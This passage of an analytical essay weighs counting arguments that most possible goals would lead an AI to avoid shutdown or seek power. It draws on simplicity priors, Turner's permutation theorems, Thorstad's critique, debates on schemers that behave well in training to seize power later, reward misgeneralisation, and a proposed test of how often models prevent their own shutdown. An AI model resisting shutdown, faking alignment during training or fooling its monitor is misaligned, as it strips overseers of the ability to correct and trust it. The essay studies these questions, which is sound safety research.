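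A fixed constant hardly matters for a file whose shortest description has a billion bits, but it can matter for Yudkowsky's programs, which have at most 1000 bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's view that reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of 100 bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of about 10^30. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

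Even a small constant c can undermine a guarantee of 90%. Suppose that in one language the goals that favour X outweigh the others by nine to one. With c = 2, a second language could at worst divide the weight of the first group by four and multiply the weight of the second by four. The ratio would then be 9 to 16, giving X a share of 36%. With c = 10, the minimum share that the theorem guarantees X is less than one part in 100,000.

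Two ordinary languages probably wouldn't lengthen every program on one side while shortening every program on the other, so we can learn little about Python and Lisp from these worst cases. But they show that the invariance theorem isn't enough to prove that a 90% claim true in one language is also true in another. Results that hold for every goal with any preferences, such as Tarsney's theorem about interiority, don't have this problem.

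### A language that favours Off

It is easy to construct a language in which staying in operation fails to reach 90%. Take an ordinary language whose programs compute utilities between 0 and 1, and define a new language with two rules:

- If a program begins with 1, remove that bit and run the rest as an ordinary program.
- If a program begins with 0, remove that bit, run the rest as an ordinary program, and add 2 to the utility of every outcome in which the agent shuts down immediately.

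The new language can express every goal the old one can, using one extra bit. But every goal whose description begins with 0 favours Off, because shutting down immediately is worth at least 2 and anything else at most 1.

Each ordinary program now appears twice, once after a 0 and once after a 1, so the programs that begin with 0 have half the total weight. These programs all favour Off, and some of the programs that begin with 1 may too. At least half the weight therefore belongs to programs that do not favour staying in operation.

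The construction works for a plain count too, since half the strings of any length begin with 0. Yudkowsky's tractability filter makes matters worse for X. It would remove the goal about the hash of the universe's quantum state, but it would keep the goal written as a 0 followed by the same program, because an agent with that goal can do very well by shutting down.

We could also treat only programs that begin with 1111 as ordinary and apply the second rule to programs that begin with any of the other fifteen four-bit strings. Off would then be best for at least 94% of the weight. If the rule instead rewarded the agent for staying on, the language would favour X just as strongly.

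A more general theorem shows that the phrase "favours short programs" rules out little. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, consider weights on possible sources of data instead of on goals. The weights must be positive and sum to at most one, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. They prove that for any such weights, some universal machine produces the same mixture of sources when it runs on random bits. Their construction assigns shorter codes to sources with higher weights, so a source with a weight of 1/4 could have a two-bit code. We can assign codes to a numbered list of goals in the same way.

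### Bad languages for an ideal agent

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies a similar problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a language that makes AIXI follow that policy. The language gives a large weight to an environment that works normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than some small amount of reward ε. It never discovers that deviating would not actually end its rewards, because the environment with the penalty looks the same as a normal one until the agent deviates.

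Another of their languages makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program in this language begins with a key that scrambles the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

The invariance theorem applies to these languages. For an agent that only predicts a computable sequence of bits, it implies that changing the language changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI's behaviour, because an agent that never tries an action may never correct its beliefs about it.

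Leike and Hutter's results on Legg-Hutter intelligence are the closest parallel to a share of goals. Legg-Hutter intelligence is the total reward a policy earns across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the length of its program. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, we can choose a language that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like. A share of goals depends on the language in the same way, because it is also a total over programs weighted by length, and no observation corrects the weights.

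The results about AIXI's behaviour apply less directly, because they concern beliefs about the environment. Beliefs affect which policy is best for each goal, but Arbital's definition uses our own beliefs about the universe, which already reflect a great deal of evidence.

### Ruling out contrived languages

One could object that nobody would choose such a language. Leike and Hutter also call their machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

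One possible test is whether an ordinary language can interpret the new one with a short program. Müller describes a universal machine that would fail this test. It prints a particular string of a million random bits whenever its program is 0, so an interpreter for it would have to contain the whole string. The machine gives this string more than half the weight, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the opposite kind of machine, which hardly ever prints a row of zeros and so makes one of the simplest strings count as complex.

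The test is less effective against the language that favours Off. Its interpreter has to check one bit, recognise immediate shutdown and add 2, which might take very little code. Leike and Hutter's threatening language can also have a short interpreter if the policy it enforces is simple. Conversely, with ε = 1/1000, running the ordinary machine's programs on theirs takes only ten extra bits. They also point out that a limit on interpreter length requires a reference language, which someone still has to choose.

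Müller tried to avoid this choice by using the machines to determine one another's weights. In this process, a universal machine receives random bits until it starts to act as another universal machine, and the process then repeats from that machine. The machine with the million-bit string has a 50% chance of becoming an ordinary machine after one bit, but an ordinary machine is extremely unlikely to become that one. If the process spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights that don't depend on the starting machine.

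Müller proves that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. In one sequence of machines, each is more likely than the last to lead to its successor, and a process that starts at the first machine has a more than 28% chance of never returning to it. Smaller sets of machines can have definite shares, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that other methods would leave a similar ambiguity, because we can always rename a machine's outputs.

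Suppose there is one outcome under Off and nine under On. We can rename a language by running each program as usual and then reshuffling the utilities it gives to the ten outcomes. Turner noted that his permutation theorems also apply to simplicity measures, and permuting a simplicity measure gives the simplicity measure of a renamed language. By the argument with nine copies, the renamed measures under which On is more likely to be best therefore outnumber those under which Off is more likely to be best by at least nine to one.

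So On can't win in every universal language, but it wins in most renamed versions of any one language. Averaging over all the renamings gives the symmetric measure again, and its result depends on how finely we divide On and Off into outcomes. Most of the renamed languages are contrived, so the fact that On wins in most of them is only weak evidence that it wins in Python.

A more useful test would require X to reach 90% in several languages designed for purposes unrelated to an agent's shutdown, such as Python, Lisp and the language of Turing machines. Yudkowsky also removes most of Python's system libraries, which is sensible because a library can reduce a complicated goal to a single command. His reasons for thinking that paperclip and diamond makers need energy do not depend on syntax, so X might well pass this test, but nobody has calculated its share in any language.

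The programs also need a second language to describe the outcomes they evaluate, and Arbital leaves that choice open too. If a description lists the position of every atom, a program for diamonds could count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. A program for paperclips would have to define their shape, and one for keeping a button pressed would have to identify the button. If the first bit of the description records whether the agent is running, a goal that favours Off needs only one short line, even in an ordinary programming language like Python.

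### Turner's lower bound

Turner argued that a simplicity measure cannot make power-seeking goals negligible. If he is right, we can't expect nearly all simple goals to be harmless in any reasonable language, with only complicated ones leading an agent to seek power.

As in Shah's suggestion, permuting a goal costs c extra bits, so the new goal keeps at least 2^(−c) of the old one's weight. Turner applies a single permutation to every goal that favours Off, which turns them all into different goals that favour On, so we can add up the weights:

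weight(goals favouring On) ≥ 2^(−c) × weight(goals favouring Off)

To keep c small, Turner suggested a program that tries every permutation of the states until it finds one that meets the theorem's conditions. He first thought this made c the same for every environment, but later corrected himself, because c has to include a description of the environment.

Negating the goal is a shorter method that works when Off leads to a single outcome. If U ranks that outcome above all the others, −U ranks it below them, so On is best. Negation requires no description of the environment and might add one character, or eight bits, to a Python program. Goals that favour On would then have at least 1/256 of the weight of goals that favour Off. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) relies on a similar fact about negation. It shows that, in a reasonable language,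 a description of what a person wants and how they act on it is about as complex as one that negates both parts.

Neither method proves that most goals favour On. If we leave out ties, Turner's inequality guarantees On a share of only

1 / (1 + 2^c)

The guaranteed share is 1/257 when c = 8 and about one in a million when c = 20. Even if the permutation took no extra bits to describe, the guaranteed share would be only one half. The inequality also holds in the language built to favour Off, where at least half the weight lies outside X.

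Turner recognised that some languages might give especially short programs to goals that don't seek power. He still expected the true share of power-seeking goals to be far above his lower bound, because the bound counts only those obtained by permuting other goals. Many power-seeking goals may have short programs of their own. That is plausible, but a power-seeking majority would then depend on the total weight of those programs, which nobody has estimated.

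Negation also limits how rare the exceptions can be, because it turns every goal that ranks shutdown last into one that ranks it first. If negating a goal adds eight bits to its description, the goals that rank shutdown first have at least 1/256 of the weight of those that rank it last.

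## Whether a majority of possible goals predicts the goals an agent will have

Even if we settled how to divide outcomes and which language to write goals in, and then showed that staying in operation is best for 90% of goals, we still wouldn't know what a particular AI system will do. Its goal comes from how its developers built and trained it, not from a random draw over possible goals.

Yudkowsky accepts that a majority of possible goals doesn't predict the goals an agent will have. In Arbital, he writes that claims about convergence describe a logical property of the space of possible agents and are "not futurological predictions". They imply that developers who want an agent that doesn't gather resources would have to build it that way on purpose. They don't establish how likely developers are to want such an agent, try to build one, or succeed. He gives the example of someone who treasures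 a particular oak tree. That person won't cut it down for wood, even though most of the utility functions they could have had would favour doing so.

Other proponents also limit their claims. Turner and colleagues treat designers' intentions as information that counting permutations leaves out, and they make no claim about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale. Tarsney says he is not defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

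To predict behaviour, we could keep the formula for share(X) but replace μ with the probability that a given method of building agents will produce each goal. The dispute is about whether any of the measures over possible goals tells us much about these probabilities. A measure fitted to one training method would also support only a narrower claim, about agents trained that way. Tarsney points out that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals.

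### How far an agent would go

Thorstad argues that warnings about AI catastrophe need more than Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) or Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to pursue it). They also need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. People often seek some resources, as Thorstad does when he hopes to be paid every month, but almost nobody tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most of them don't want to rule it.

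He accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", because their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering anyone. In his reconstruction, shutdown avoidance answers the objection that people could switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, so it matters only once someone has shown that the system would try. The tendency of agents to seek POWER doesn't show this either, since having more of it only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

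Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how far an agent would go. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. But he understates what the theorems cover, because they apply to reward functions of every kind, not just those of agents that already want to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, which is on Bostrom's list, so if the counts carried over to real agents, they would support Goal Pursuit for that one item. An agent that resisted shutdown in order to save whales would also be a problem for anyone who needed to correct it, even if it didn't want to rule the world.

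### Reshuffled values and likely values

Thorstad's other main objection is to the measure itself. He calls permutations "motivationally inert", meaning that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment that values End at 3, the two inner states of the left room at 2, the two inner states of the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these values among the eight states. If the agent cares only about its average reward, 1,210 arrangements (72%) lead it to stay out of End, 321 (19%) lead it to shut down, and 149 are ties. These proportions don't change what the original agent does.

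The other arrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had one of them. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to read the argument. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment would probably have given it values that favour avoiding shutdown.

He replies with the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who mildly enjoys robbery and regards helping as terrible, but he doesn't think that different parents, genes and schooling could easily have made him that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the ways to assign his four values to the four actions would make some crime the best choice, yet he would be no more likely to have turned out a criminal.

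This shows that counting permutations isn't enough to establish how likely they are. But the example is convincing because we already know a good deal about how people acquire values, including that upbringing doesn't shuffle them at random. We have much less experience of what training does to an advanced AI system.

Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It might well learn that people consider shutdown better, but whether it would act on this depends on its goal, and an agent with a different goal could understand human morality equally well.

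### When developers miss the goal they want

Defenders of the counting argument have a good reply to the old lady example, which is that developers may be unable to choose reliably among the permutations. Suppose they want an agent that accepts shutdown. Let e be the probability that their method gives it some other goal, and let s be the share of these mistaken goals that favour staying in operation. If the intended goal never does, then

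P(agent favours staying in operation) = e × s

Suppose developers miss their intended goal with probability e, and a missed goal leads the agent to seek power with probability s. The probability of getting a power-seeking agent this way is e × s. If s is 0.9, that is 9% when developers miss one time in ten and 0.09% when they miss one time in a thousand. The counting arguments can't be used to estimate e, and they help estimate s only if developers' mistakes are spread over goals in the way the measure assumes. Turner and Tadepalli's argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* doesn't provide an estimate of e either. They warn that a training method that can be pointed at many different outcomes might produce agents that seek power over people, but the same flexibility could help developers point it at something harmless.

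So the reply needs evidence about how often training fails to produce the intended goal, and what goals it produces instead. Thorstad reviews some known cases. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which learned to open chests with keys, came to value the keys too, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

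These mistakes don't look like random permutations. The key collector pursued something that had accompanied success in training. Its new goal was close to the intended one, as we would expect if training can confuse keys with chests but not with every other object in the game. This counts against the symmetric measures, but it doesn't mean that the agent has less reason to stay in operation. If it could plan ahead, it would need to keep running to collect keys just as much as to open chests.

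The formula also assumes that the intended goal accepts shutdown. Thorstad notes that some people argue alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. If they are right, an agent might resist shutdown even if its developers gave it exactly the goal they intended. The relevant share would then be a share of the goals people find useful, which avoids the problem of sampling from all possible goals but requires an argument about what useful goals have in common.

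Thorstad doubts that mistakes in modern systems would be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that disempowering them hardly mattered. He argues that the known mistakes involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

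This is some evidence that a language model won't interpret an instruction in an absurdly literal way. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because an agent that planned to disempower people would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad makes this point himself when he discusses how hard it is to detect misaligned goals.

### Networks that fit the training data

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that counting fails badly when applied to trained systems. It criticizes an argument about "schemers", systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had observed that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high rewards, because earning them would help it later. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. So there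 are, in some sense, more possible schemers than possible non-schemers, and one might expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than they will handle in use. Of the functions that fit those examples, many more give wrong answers on other inputs than give right ones. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that has merely memorised its examples.

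They take their numbers from an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw 992 problems, which leaves 99,999,008 unseen. The number of functions that answer all the training problems correctly is therefore

19,999^99,999,008

The share of these that would get even half the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but the network still learned to add.

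Belrose and Pope cite work showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, and produced some that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance elsewhere. In one case, such networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would have scored 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks often had settings close to those of the good ones, but ordinary training didn't find them.

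Training is therefore very different from a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we shouldn't use the principle of indifference to predict AI systems' goals, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their evidence rules out giving each function equal weight, but it doesn't show what would happen with unequal weights or establish a figure as low as 0.1%.

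### Counting implementations

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a sound count would include every way of implementing each function. For example, if a set of data points lies on a straight line, only one line passes through them all, while an enormous number of curves do. But if we also count programs padded with code that does nothing, the line can be implemented in more ways than any one complicated curve.

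This is the padding argument that turned a plain count of programs into a weight of 2^(−k). Under that measure, a network should find the simple pattern and apply it to new cases, so the failed prediction about memorising no longer follows. Hubinger's count is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to everything a network might compute, not just to utility functions.

It is less clear what a measure that favours short specifications implies about goals. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant compared two specifications, "The goal is" and "The goal is helpfulness". The first is shorter because it leaves the goal to whatever is in the system's memory, so the measure might favour systems with arbitrary goals, as the plain count does. Another participant wondered what counting added once simplicity supplied the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000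 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong.

Belrose accepts that neural networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, but says she would be shocked if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. If she is right, a measure over programs might explain why the argument about addition fails without predicting which goals a network will learn.

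Turner suggested counting the possible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings can compute the same function, and he cites evidence that the share of settings that do so is a good guide to how often training finds that function. This makes a count of settings a much better candidate than a count of functions, since it describes the systems developers actually train. But to use it, one would have to estimate what share of the settings that perform well also give the network a goal that favours X. Turner thinks anyone who could do this could probably make fundamental contributions to deep learning theory. Hubinger agreed that we don't yet understand the space of parameters well enough to make that estimate.

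### What a count can say in ignorance

Carlsmith defended a weaker use of counting. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that he chose a Chinese restaurant. That weight wouldn't change much if we learned that he played golf last week, even though the city has many more cinemas than golf courses.

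Carlsmith similarly thinks that, before anyone had tested neural networks, it might have been reasonable to expect them to memorise their training examples. Their success at generalising is evidence against scheming only if whatever steers training away from memorising also steers it away from schemers. This isn't obvious, because a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so it hasn't memorised its examples as an addition network does when it fails to generalise.

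Belrose and Pope reply that the weaker argument still relies on indifference, now applied to an ill-defined set of "ways" a system might turn out. Carlsmith is closer to his critics than this suggests, since he agrees that good evidence about the biases of training would quickly outweigh a count of possibilities, just as learning that Bob hates Chinese food would outweigh the number of Chinese restaurants. His argument is a reason to take a possibility seriously when we know very little, but it can't support a probability anywhere near Yudkowsky's 90%.

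*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's question about random lines to argue that we should study how training selects systems before assigning probabilities to their goals. In the discussion, its author drew a comparison with evolution. Probably only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful.

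A critic answered that almost any reasonable way of sampling goals would make friendly ones rare unless someone built in a preference for them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" because it counts possible sampling methods. The author's reply is fair, but developers do try to build in such a preference, and the disagreement is largely about how well they can do it. The author also accepted that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how people train these systems.

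This exchange concerns how many goals are friendly, not how many favour some strategy X. A friendly goal could give the agent a strong reason to gather resources, and an unfriendly one might give it none, for example because the goal is short-lived. Even if we knew what share of the goals produced by training would be friendly, we would still need to work out what the best plans for the friendly and unfriendly goals have in common.

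### Drawing from the goals that fit training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the permutation argument to trained agents. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's choices during training are optimal. They also assume the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from this set.

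In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

The theorem assumes that the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and that all rewards are zero or higher. Shutting down leads to a terminal state. Neither this terminal state nor any other state the agent can reach from the new state appeared in training. The agent received none of the new states' rewards in training, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that swapping those rewards produces another reward function in the training-compatible set.

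The swaps resemble those in the earlier theorems, with one important change. The agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state, one to which it can keep returning, again and again. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches the state on step k and then stays there,

V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ)

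With γ = 0.9, a state 20 steps away has V ≈ 1.35, and a state 30 steps away has V ≈ 0.47. With γ = 0.99, the state 30 steps away has V ≈ 75.

Suppose shutting down is best, and consider a recurrent state with V above 1. The reward for shutting down must be higher than that state's reward, since otherwise the agent would do better going there and collecting its reward repeatedly. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best. With n such states, the theorem about several swaps implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving out ties. Patient agents have a larger n because they give more weight to distant states.

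Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and would like later work to relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold. Some of these assumptions favour the result from the start. Their agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, whereas the agent in the eight-state environment collects End's reward at every step. They also rule out negative rewards. If every other state had a negative reward, the agent would do best to shut down and avoid further losses.

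The claim that swapped goals remain compatible also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states from the ones it saw in training, or that their rewards would not have changed its choices. If the agent could have shut down during training but never did, a goal that gives shutdown an enormous reward would conflict with its behaviour, even though the agent never visited that state.

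The uniform draw is harder to defend. Suppose two goals fit the training of an agent that learned to collect coins. One values coins everywhere. The other values coins in every state the agent saw in training, but in the new situation gives their value to shutting down. The draw makes these goals equally likely. Belrose and Pope's addition example shows the problem with this: a network that adds correctly and one that adds correctly on only 992 problems fit their training equally well, but training is not equally likely to produce them.

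But replacing the uniform draw doesn't necessarily reverse the conclusion. An agent that values coins everywhere has a reason to avoid shutdown if there are more coins to collect, and so does an agent that wants to reach the end of the level, at least until it gets there. In these cases the prediction is based on what the agent is likely to have learned rather than on how many ways there are to assign values to unfamiliar states.

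### Whether more training narrows the choice

Developers can also change which goals fit the training data. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of CoinRun's training episodes was enough to fix the problem. The agent learned to go to the coin, although it could have learned some bizarre rule that also fitted the new episodes. If training generally works like this, the mistaken goals that agents learn come from only some of the goals that fit the data, and developers can remove some of these mistaken goals by adding suitable examples.

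Another participant thought this would stop working for a much more capable agent. An agent that understood it was in training could give the right answers whatever its goal was, because doing so would help it pursue that goal later. Nearly every goal would then fit the training data, and more examples wouldn't rule out many of them. The participant didn't think CoinRun agents could do anything like this.

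*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a capable system with misaligned goals of broad scope would behave as its supervisors wanted as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. The resulting rewards would reinforce the misaligned goals that motivated this behaviour. Once the system noticed that training had ended, it would seek power more directly.

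If this is right, we can infer little about such a system's goal from its good behaviour in training. But that doesn't make all goals equally likely. Training would first have to produce an agent capable of this reasoning, and by then the agent would already have some goal, which might be close to the intended one. We need to know which goals training tends to produce before the agent can hide them, and we can't learn that from the set of goals compatible with its later behaviour.

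### Reward functions and the goals inside an agent

Turner has since rejected the view, on which much of his early work relied, that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. He argues that in modern reinforcement learning, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. An agent may learn to do things that earned it rewards without caring about reward, or even representing it. The share of reward functions whose best policies avoid shutdown therefore need not match the share of trained agents that would try to avoid it.

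Ngo had pressed him on this earlier. He argued that an optimal policy for a complicated environment is like a cheat sheet that lists the right action for every situation, and that this differs from skill. He also thought that the goals agents learn might be distributed very differently from reward functions. He gave a hypothetical in which training easily produces agents that follow rules and hardly ever produces agents that plan for consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing convergent instrumental goals.

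At the time, Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified case to study before adding the complications of real agents. He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that his own work was much less useful because he hadn't listened. By 2024, he was calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing the two papers on power-seeking as the reason.

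He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to make plans. If an agent compares the outcomes it can foresee and picks the one it values most, then reshuffling those values changes its choice in the way the theorems describe. We would then need a measure over internal goals and over the ways an agent might divide the world into outcomes, and the theorems don't provide either.

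Belrose and Pope doubt that we could predict a system's behavior even from an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a second network to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it compares enough plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the second network, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever without operating on anyone. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers or hack into its own server to prevent lawsuits.

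On their view, talk of goals summarises patterns in what a system does, so a measure over goals would have to come from a measure over behaviour. Belrose later said that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The hospital example supports only the conclusion that searching for high scores on a learned test need not amount to planning in the world. We can't infer from it what to expect from a system that keeps a model of its situation and uses that model to choose among long sequences of actions.

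Turner makes a similar exception for systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. His criticism of counting arguments covers only systems that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive light training from human feedback, and he worries about people turning AI into agents and giving them large projects to complete. Developers are trying to give those agents goals, so whether training would produce a goal by accident matters less than which goal it will produce.

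### What counting a model's choices would measure

Researchers could directly measure the share of goals that lead a model to take the same instrumental action by giving it many different goals and counting how often it takes that action. Suppose they write 200 goals, test the model with each one in its instructions, and give it a chance to prevent its own shutdown in every test. If it does so in 150 tests, the share is 75%.

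This figure comes from a measure that gives each goal on the researchers' list a weight of 1/200. Another team might write a list with more short-lived tasks and get a much lower figure from the same model. Neither figure would estimate the share under Yudkowsky's measure unless the researchers drew their goals from his set of programs. A list based on the tasks people give to such models would be more useful for predicting what those models will do, but less informative about possible goals in general.

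The researchers would also have to separate instrumental reasoning from habit in their count. A model might prevent shutdown because its training data included many stories in which machines do so, or because it learned in training to finish whatever it starts. To test this, the researchers could include goals that shutting down would serve, such as using as little electricity as possible over the next hour. If the model prevented shutdown just as often for these goals, the behaviour would be common across goals even though it was not a good strategy for all of them.
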